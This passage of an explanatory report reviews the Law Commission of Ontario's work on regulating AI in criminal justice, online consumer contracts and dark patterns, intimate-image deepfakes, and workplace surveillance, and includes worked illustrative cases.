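People who work in the system wrote the other three papers. *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing, and Recidivism* (D'Andrea and Christian, 2025) returned to the subject of the American study. D'Andrea is a lawyer at Legal Aid Ontario, and Christian, a law professor, had co-written the commentary on the 2020 report. *AI at Trial and on Appeal* (Thompson and Neubauer, 2025) dealt with the courtroom. Thompson works for the Ministry of the Attorney General, which often opposes defence lawyers such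 as Neubauer in court. *AI and Systemic Oversight Mechanisms in Criminal Justice* (McPhail, Pratt and Singh, 2025) dealt with oversight beyond individual cases. McPhail, Pratt and Singh came from the privacy commissioner's office, Legal Aid Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission.

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) took written submissions until July 2025 and held round tables, including one in Toronto on AI evidence and one in Vancouver on police facial recognition. More than 1,400 people across Ontario contributed, according to CBA National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). The LCO reported broad consensus on the need for clear legal standards, meaningful oversight and safeguards. But in its *Toronto Roundtable Report* (2025), it warned readers not to treat the views summarised there as a consensus or attribute them to any participant. The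 LCO had hoped to finish by early 2026 but finished in October.

### The 29 recommendations

Fritsch and Thomas wrote the Law Commission of Ontario's final report, *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), released on October 22. In the executive summary, quoted by So (2026) in *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice*, they stated that no Canadian government had yet enacted laws or regulations on AI use by police or criminal courts. General law, including the Charter and privacy statutes, still applies, but legislators did not write it with AI in mind.

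Recommendations 1 to 3 call for a provincial framework for "responsible AI" in criminal justice. At present, police, prosecutors and courts may each adopt AI under different policies, even though their work ends up in the same case. The framework would give them, defence lawyers and legal aid common guidance on matters such as public disclosure, impact assessments and continuous auditing. The Ontario government would have to lead, but the framework would also guarantee judicial independence, which limits how far ministers can direct the courts.

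A framework alone might have no more force than a policy, so under recommendations 4 to 9 the legislature would pass a binding law, as in the LCO's mixed model. It could amend EDSTA, whose AI duties do not yet apply to anyone, or pass a companion statute. AI systems would have to comply with the Charter, human rights and privacy law, and the rules of fair criminal procedure. The preamble would adopt a precautionary principle. In environmental law, this means that governments should not wait for full scientific proof before guarding against serious harm. For police AI, it would support introducing safeguards before a tool has a record of wrongful arrests.

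The precautionary principle is too important to put only in a preamble, which helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duty. In 2024 the LCO itself wanted the principles of trustworthy AI in the body of Bill 194, as Law360 reported. The precautionary principle will matter only if the legislature also writes strong operative sections.

Those sections would include mandatory risk categories, which recommendations 10 to 15 develop into a risk management framework. Software that transcribes a hearing poses very different dangers from software that picks a suspect from a crowd, so one set of rules would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. The province would define the categories, the permitted uses and the measures needed to reduce each risk, and the police, prosecutors and other users would apply them.

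Recommendations 16 to 20 address the difficulty of knowing which AI systems police and courts use and whether they work. Ontario would create a public AI register, standard risk assessments, and rules on purchasing and "digital sovereignty" (broadly, keeping control over data and systems that outside companies may supply). A dedicated body would supervise AI across criminal justice. Until it is set up, existing institutions would take on extra duties, including the Inspector General of Policing, who monitors police services, and the Law Enforcement Complaints Agency, which handles public complaints about police. Police services would report their AI use to these two bodies, and the public would get an annual report. None of this would bind the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), because a province cannot regulate how a federal force runs itself.

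The division of powers matters even more for recommendations 21 to 24, on evidence. Under Canada's constitution, Parliament makes criminal law and procedure, including the rules of evidence for criminal trials, so Ontario cannot enact its own test for admitting AI evidence in those trials. The provinces run the courts, oversee local police and conduct most prosecutions. Fritsch and Thomas propose a joint federal-provincial committee to consult and recommend basic safeguards. Ontario has more freedom in civil cases, where its Civil Rules Committee has already drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, as Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

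The last five recommendations address the imbalance between the prosecution and a defendant who cannot afford an expert. The Ministry of the Attorney General would increase funding for Legal Aid Ontario, which would set up an AI centre to train defence lawyers, research the issues and support test cases. Legal Aid Ontario had a strong presence in the project, but the argument for the funding does not depend on who made it, because defendants gain little from the right to challenge an algorithm if their lawyers cannot pay anyone to examine it.

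### An illustration: a facial recognition match

In this fictional case, a man robs a shop and a camera records his face. Police compare the image with 500,000 booking photographs. The software is set so that it wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. Even if the robber has never been arrested, the search will produce about five candidates on average, all of them innocent. An investigator picks one of them, a man who lives nearby, and puts his photograph in a line-up. The shopkeeper chooses him.

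The software selected the man because he looks like the robber, and the shopkeeper may have picked him out of the line-up for the same reason. The line-up therefore does not independently confirm the software's match.

No Ontario statute specifies when police may run such a search, how good the image must be or what other evidence they need before an arrest. Privacy law and the Charter set outer limits, and the privacy commissioner has issued non-binding guidelines.

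After the arrest, the prosecution must disclose all relevant information it holds, whether or not it helps its case. That should include the search and the other four candidates. But if the police treated the match only as a lead, they may have recorded little about it, and the defence may not know what to ask for. To get the software's test results and code, which the vendor holds, the defence would usually have to ask the judge for an order and show that the records are likely relevant. That is difficult for a lawyer who has never seen them.

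At trial, the prosecution may call only the shopkeeper. The judge would then not need to decide whether the software was reliable, even though the software is the reason the man is in court. If the prosecution relied on the match, it would probably need an expert, and the judge could examine the method's reliability. The defence would want its own expert too, and could also ask the judge to exclude evidence that police obtained by violating the Charter.

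Under the LCO's proposals, most of the changes would come before the robbery. The police service would have assessed the tool and listed it on the public register, and the tool's risk category would determine the required safeguards. These might include rules that a match alone cannot justify an arrest, or that officers must record every search. The purchasing contract could require the vendor to release test results. Regular audits might show that the tool makes more mistakes with some racial groups. The man's lawyer would know from the register that the police had the software, and could ask Legal Aid's AI centre for help challenging it.

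The trial itself is harder to predict, because the committee on evidence would first have to agree on rules and the responsible governments or courts would then have to adopt them. Until then, the judge would apply the same law as today, but the search would be better documented and the defence better prepared.

### Should police and courts govern their own tools?

The LCO does not oppose AI in criminal justice. Fritsch and Thomas wrote that many AI technologies can improve public safety, investigations, and the efficiency and fairness of criminal proceedings. They also wrote that predictive policing, facial recognition and generative AI have proven risks, which fall most heavily on racialised and low-income communities. Police forces are nonetheless adopting facial recognition, predictive policing, video analytics and AI-assisted report writing, according to CBA National Magazine.

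There is a reasonable case for letting the institutions that use AI tools set their own rules. They understand their work, can change a policy in weeks and can test a tool on a small scale. In 2022, years before the province had any comparable law, the Toronto Police Services Board adopted an AI policy that sorts tools by risk and prohibits the most dangerous uses. CBA National Magazine reported that Canadian prosecutors may use pre-approved prompts in Microsoft Copilot for research and legal memos, a modest and sensible internal control. Courts also have a constitutional argument, because judges would be less independent if they took instructions from a minister on how to prepare judgments.

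Fritsch acknowledged that self-governance models exist, but told the magazine that "we need more comprehensive, coherent policies". Canadian experience supports him. Toronto officers tried out Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of photographs taken from the internet, before their chief learned of it and stopped them in February 2020. In 2021 the federal privacy commissioner found that the RCMP had broken privacy law by using the same service. Toronto's policy came after its officers had used Clearview, and it does not cover other cities' police services. For the courts, the LCO recognises the problem and proposes building judicial independence into the framework, but leaves open who could check a court's own use of AI.

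The foreign evidence is less one-sided. The magazine reported that more than 50 American cities cancelled contracts with Flock Safety, a supplier of licence plate readers, in 2026 amid public opposition. These cancellations suggest that police can lose a tool if the public does not trust how they use it, and show that local control can work, at least where residents know what their police have bought. In Britain, where local forces have also chosen their own tools, police in England and Wales scanned more than 4.6 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024. In 2025, a British government report recommended new regulation, data audits and more human oversight.

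The LCO warned that without a framework people in Ontario would face more police surveillance and privacy violations, according to Law360 Canada's *Ontario urged to regulate AI use in criminal justice sector*. The article, published four days after the LCO released its report, included no response from the Ontario government, police or rights groups. The province's record gives limited reason for optimism, since the legislature passed Bill 194 without the express coverage of police and courts that the LCO had requested.

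## Online contracts, deepfakes and workplace monitoring

Most of the LCO's work on AI concerns governments, police and courts. Its other technology projects since the defamation report deal mainly with private parties: companies that write the contracts their customers agree to, people who make and share fake sexual images, and employers who monitor their staff.

### What a click agrees to

A terms of service contract is the standard contract a consumer accepts by clicking or tapping to use a digital product. The company writes the terms, and the consumer must accept all of them or go without the product. Standard contracts are older than the internet, and appear on the backs of event tickets and on signs in parking lots. By the late 1990s, Canadian and American courts also accepted them for boxed software. All of these contracts are based on notice, which means that, within limits, the terms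 bind a consumer who has not read them if the company gave a fair opportunity to do so.

Few people read online contracts before accepting them. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Improving Consumer Protection in the Digital Marketplace* (2024) cites an estimate that the average American would need more than 250 hours a year to read every online contract they accept. In a study of people shopping for software, only one or two in every 1,000 opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part. Other research found that people who read the terms were just as likely to buy when the contract was one-sided, which gives companies little reason to compete by offering fairer terms.

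Not reading an online contract can be sensible. Margaret Jane Radin, a contracts scholar, pointed out that people don't expect to understand the terms, often can't find a supplier with better ones, and assume that nobody could enforce a really harmful one.

Older consumer law tools don't work well here. Disclosure rules can lead companies to add text to protect themselves, which makes contracts longer. Bans on deceptive or "unconscionable" (grossly unfair) terms apply online too, but consumers have to notice a problem before they can complain. Lawsuits cost far more than most online purchases, and many contracts send disputes to a foreign court or to private arbitration. The Supreme Court of Canada has refused to enforce some of these clauses. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), it let a British Columbia woman sue at home despite a clause that required her to sue in California. She had started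 the case in 2012, so it took five years to decide where it could be heard.

### A review that overlapped with a new law

Ryan Fritsch led the LCO's consumer project, which began in 2021, when the Ontario government was already reviewing its Consumer Protection Act, 2002. The LCO released a consultation paper on June 22, 2023, and took comments until August 31, according to the backgrounders in the LCO's *Consumer Protection in the Digital Marketplace* (2023). The government introduced its bill in October, the LCO testified on it in November, and the Consumer Protection Act, 2023 received royal assent on December 6.

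Fritsch and Thomas's final report, with 32 recommendations, came out on May 13, 2024, five months after the legislature passed the new Act. But the Act left so much to regulations that the report could still influence the detailed rules. The LCO says the Act also adopted several points from its earlier work, including a ban on contract terms that stop customers from posting reviews.

### The two Acts and the LCO's proposals

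| Subject | 2002 Act | 2023 Act | LCO proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A specific list for internet agreements | Details left to regulations | Prominent "key information" in plain language |
| Free and cheap services | Many protections apply only from $50 | Regulations may set a threshold | No threshold online, with case-by-case exemptions |
| Changes to terms | Allowed on conditions set by regulation | Void unless regulations allow them | Minor changes in good faith; safeguards for the rest |
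| Unfair practices | General examples | Similar examples, plus protection for reviews | Named online practices, including manipulative design |
| Young people | Age not listed as a vulnerability | Same | Age added, and a design code for services aimed at youth |
| Maximum court fine for a company | $250,000 | $500,000 | Consider fines that rise with company size |

"Key information" means the costs, risks and choices that matter most to the customer. The LCO compared two versions of a sports app. The Canadian version mentioned "affiliate advertising programs" in a single sentence of an 11,000-word contract. The European version listed the 201 companies that received users' data and let users refuse them all and keep using the app. A list that long is also hard to read, so the easy refusal probably helps people more.

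The $50 threshold dates from the 1960s, when legislators wanted to exempt small sales from paperwork. It now excludes many free services that make their money from users' data. The bans on unfair practices cover free services too, but the rules on disclosure, cooling-off periods and contract changes may not.

The LCO also wants the law to name and prohibit "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include boxes ticked in advance, false countdown timers and cancel buttons buried several menus deep. In one study, customers of a ticket reseller spent about 20 per cent more when the site hid its fees until the last step. A general ban on deception might cover many of these designs, but the LCO doubts it would be effective because people rarely complain about a trick they have not noticed.

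For young people, the LCO recommends consulting on a design code like California's, which requires the most private settings by default and limits location tracking. Requiring a parent's consent instead has two problems: parents do not read these contracts either, and strict consent rules could put some young people, such as LGBTQ teenagers, at risk. The California code is a useful drafting model, but it does not prove that the approach works. A federal judge blocked it on free speech grounds in September 2023.

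The LCO found that the ministry seldom seemed to use its powers to inspect businesses, order them to stop a practice or negotiate compliance agreements. The LCO wants more investigations and bigger penalties. Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, paid US$520 million in the United States over its treatment of children's data and its manipulative design. Ontario's new maximum fine is less than a thousandth of that. Australia allows fines of up to A$50 million for unfair contract terms, and the European Union can fine large online services up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

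Consumers could also claim statutory damages, an amount set by law, without having to prove what they lost. The Law Commission of Ontario recommended only that the province study disgorgement, which would make a company give up its profits from breaking the law, and a public registry of terms of service contracts.

### A free trial, by way of illustration

Suppose a photo-storage service offers one month free. The sign-up screen has a large "Start free trial" button. Under the contract, the plan renews automatically at $12 a month, and the company may change any term by posting a new version. A customer forgets to cancel. After six payments, the company raises the price to $18, and by the end of the first year she has paid $162.

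Under the 2002 Act, the company might argue that the disclosure rules did not apply, because each payment was below $50. If the rules did apply, the company should have told her the price and given her an express chance to accept or decline. It would also have had to meet the conditions for changing the contract. To get her $162 back, she would have to complain to the company, then to the ministry, and perhaps go to court.

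The 2023 Act would make the price increase void unless a regulation allowed it. But that year the government suggested an exception for open-ended contracts that customers can cancel at any time without a fee. This subscription would qualify, so the company could still raise the price without her consent. The LCO objected because leaving is often harder than it looks. The customer may have thousands of photographs on the service and no easy way to move them.

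Under the LCO's proposals, the sign-up screen would prominently show the $12 price and the automatic renewal. A price increase would not count as a minor change, so the company would have to notify her and give her a real chance to refuse it or leave without losing her photographs. She might still ignore the notice. The ban on hidden subscriptions and difficult cancellation would protect her better because it does not depend on her reading anything.

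### The objections from business

Business representatives told the LCO that more notices would add to their costs without helping customers, and that honest firms would lose out if nobody enforced the rules against their competitors. The LCO largely agreed and proposed a short summary instead of more fine print. It would also let companies make trivial changes, such as updating an address, without asking every customer to consent. The project's advisory committee included a business lawyer and the chief executive of Rakuten Kobo, which sells e-books.

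Removing the $50 threshold also raised fears of a flood of complaints. The LCO replied that the European Union's online dispute service had received only 17,461 formal complaints in 2020, from a population of about 448 million, and that British Columbia had no threshold. Neither fact is much evidence of what it costs businesses to comply. The LCO later made a more convincing suggestion, that the Act should apply whenever a supplier chooses to impose a written contract, however low the price. This would cover an app but not a magazine sold in a shop.

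Lawyers who advise business had also warned about the 2023 Act itself. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Ontario’s new consumer protection act one step closer to becoming law* told clients to expect more lawsuits and class actions as well as doubled fines. *The New Ontario Consumer Protection Act*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, added that terms in contracts signed before the Act took effect could become void. Statutory damages would increase companies' legal risk. If they were set at $100 per customer, a company that lost a class action covering 100,000 customers would owe $10 million, even if each customer had lost very little. The LCO correctly answers that fixed amounts make the risk more predictable, but this may not reassure companies facing liability that large.

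### Proposed rules and an uncertain start date

The ministry published its first proposals for regulations under the 2023 Act in December 2024. Thomas signed the LCO's response, *LCO Submission re Consumer Protection Regulations*, on March 10, 2025. He welcomed several proposals that matched the LCO's advice. Companies would generally need express consent for changes that materially affected the customer, and would have to explain the effects in plain language. Customers would be able to refuse a change or end the contract easily and at no cost. Recurring payments would count together towards the $50 threshold, which would help the customer in the photo-storage example.

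But the ministry proposed to keep the threshold for most purposes and addressed only one kind of dark pattern, obstacles to cancellation. Thomas also thought its list of extra charges to disclose, such as customs duties and brokerage fees, belonged to the "old economy". He wanted companies to disclose what a typical user ends up paying. He criticized a plan to publish more information about investigations, saying that consumers were "overwhelmed by information" and needed "more action".

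Later that month, Jackson, Versteegh and colleagues noted in *Incoming consumer protection changes* (2025) that the 2023 Act still had no start date. The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 1025/2025* (2025) then set July 1, 2026, as the start date for one section of the same bill. That section amends the Consumer Reporting Act, which deals with credit reports. The order did not bring the new Consumer Protection Act into force, and it is unclear whether a later order has. If not, the 2002 Act still applies.

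The Law Commission of Ontario reports that the government adopted several of its submissions on the regulations. These are probably the proposals Thomas welcomed, but proposals in a consultation paper give consumers no rights. British Columbia has moved faster, introducing amendments in February 2025 that require companies to present important terms up front and improve customers' remedies over renewals, cancellations and refunds. Jerome (2026) reported in *Amendments to B.C.’s Business Practices and Consumer Protection Act* that the province's updated consumer law was in effect by August 2026.

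### Intimate images and deepfakes

In early 2026, the LCO announced a project, led by Susie Lindsay, on intimate images and deepfakes. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, video or recording. People use sexual deepfakes to harass, extort or silence others, most often women and girls.

Ontario is the only common law province without a civil statute on sharing intimate images without consent, according to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Intimate Images and Deepfakes*. Victims can still sue. In 2018, an Ontario judge awarded damages to a woman whose former partner had posted a sexual video of her, because he had publicly disclosed private facts. That reasoning is hard to apply to a deepfake, which shows something that never happened. The same problem arises with any law based on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the LCO is studying whether protection should depend on that expectation.

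Other provinces offer victims more, although not all their laws clearly cover deepfakes. Manitoba recently amended its statute to include them. British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act, in force since January 2024, covers altered images. Victims there can ask an online tribunal, instead of a court, to order a person or platform to remove an image, and can also claim damages.

The federal government introduced Bill C-16 in December 2025. As of December 1, 2026, the LCO's project page described the bill as having amended the Criminal Code to address sexualised deepfakes. A criminal offence can deter and punish, but someone whose image is spreading usually needs it taken down within hours, and a prosecution takes longer and depends on police and prosecutors pursuing the case.

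The LCO is therefore considering orders to remove or destroy images and to prevent their creation or distribution. It is also considering whether a tribunal or a fast-track court process should issue these orders. Its 2020 defamation proposal, which leaves a post up if the author objects to removal, would be a poor model because sexual deepfakes contribute nothing to public debate and do more harm the longer they stay online.

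In June 2026, with funding from the Law Commission of Canada, the LCO held a national roundtable of legislators, policymakers, academics, litigators, technologists and victims' rights groups. The LCO promised a report by the end of the year, but as of December 1 the project page listed no documents. The project comes well after the harm began and after other provinces acted, so Ontario can learn from their laws. A broad enough definition could also cover image tools that do not exist yet.

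### Monitoring at work

Fritsch leads the other new project, on workplace surveillance. In *Workplace Surveillance*, the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) lists the tools it is studying, including software that tracks computer activity, location tracking, cameras, wearable devices that record biometric data, and algorithms that score performance. Many employers use several at once. Employers may want them for safety, security or productivity, but workers may lose privacy and struggle to challenge a score that affects their pay or shifts. The LCO is also looking at monitoring outside working hours, at home and on personal devices.

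Ontario already has a few rules. Since 2022, employers with 25 or more employees have had to keep a written policy explaining whether and how they electronically monitor staff, but this requirement does not limit what they may monitor. The Digital Platform Workers' Rights Act, 2022 requires companies such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms to explain how they calculate pay and assign work. Human rights and labour law can also apply to particular uses.

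The LCO promised a consultation paper in 2026. In mid-May the project was still at an early stage, and the LCO had not published any documents or announced an advisory committee. The project is arguably more proactive than the other two, since Ontario has not yet decided what limits to set. But employers have already bought the technology and are using it, so any new rules would have to deal with existing systems.

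The existing rules rely mostly on disclosure, which the consumer project found inadequate even for people who could, in theory, decline the contract. Workers are usually in a weaker position than consumers because they may have to give up their jobs to avoid monitoring, rather than just delete an app.
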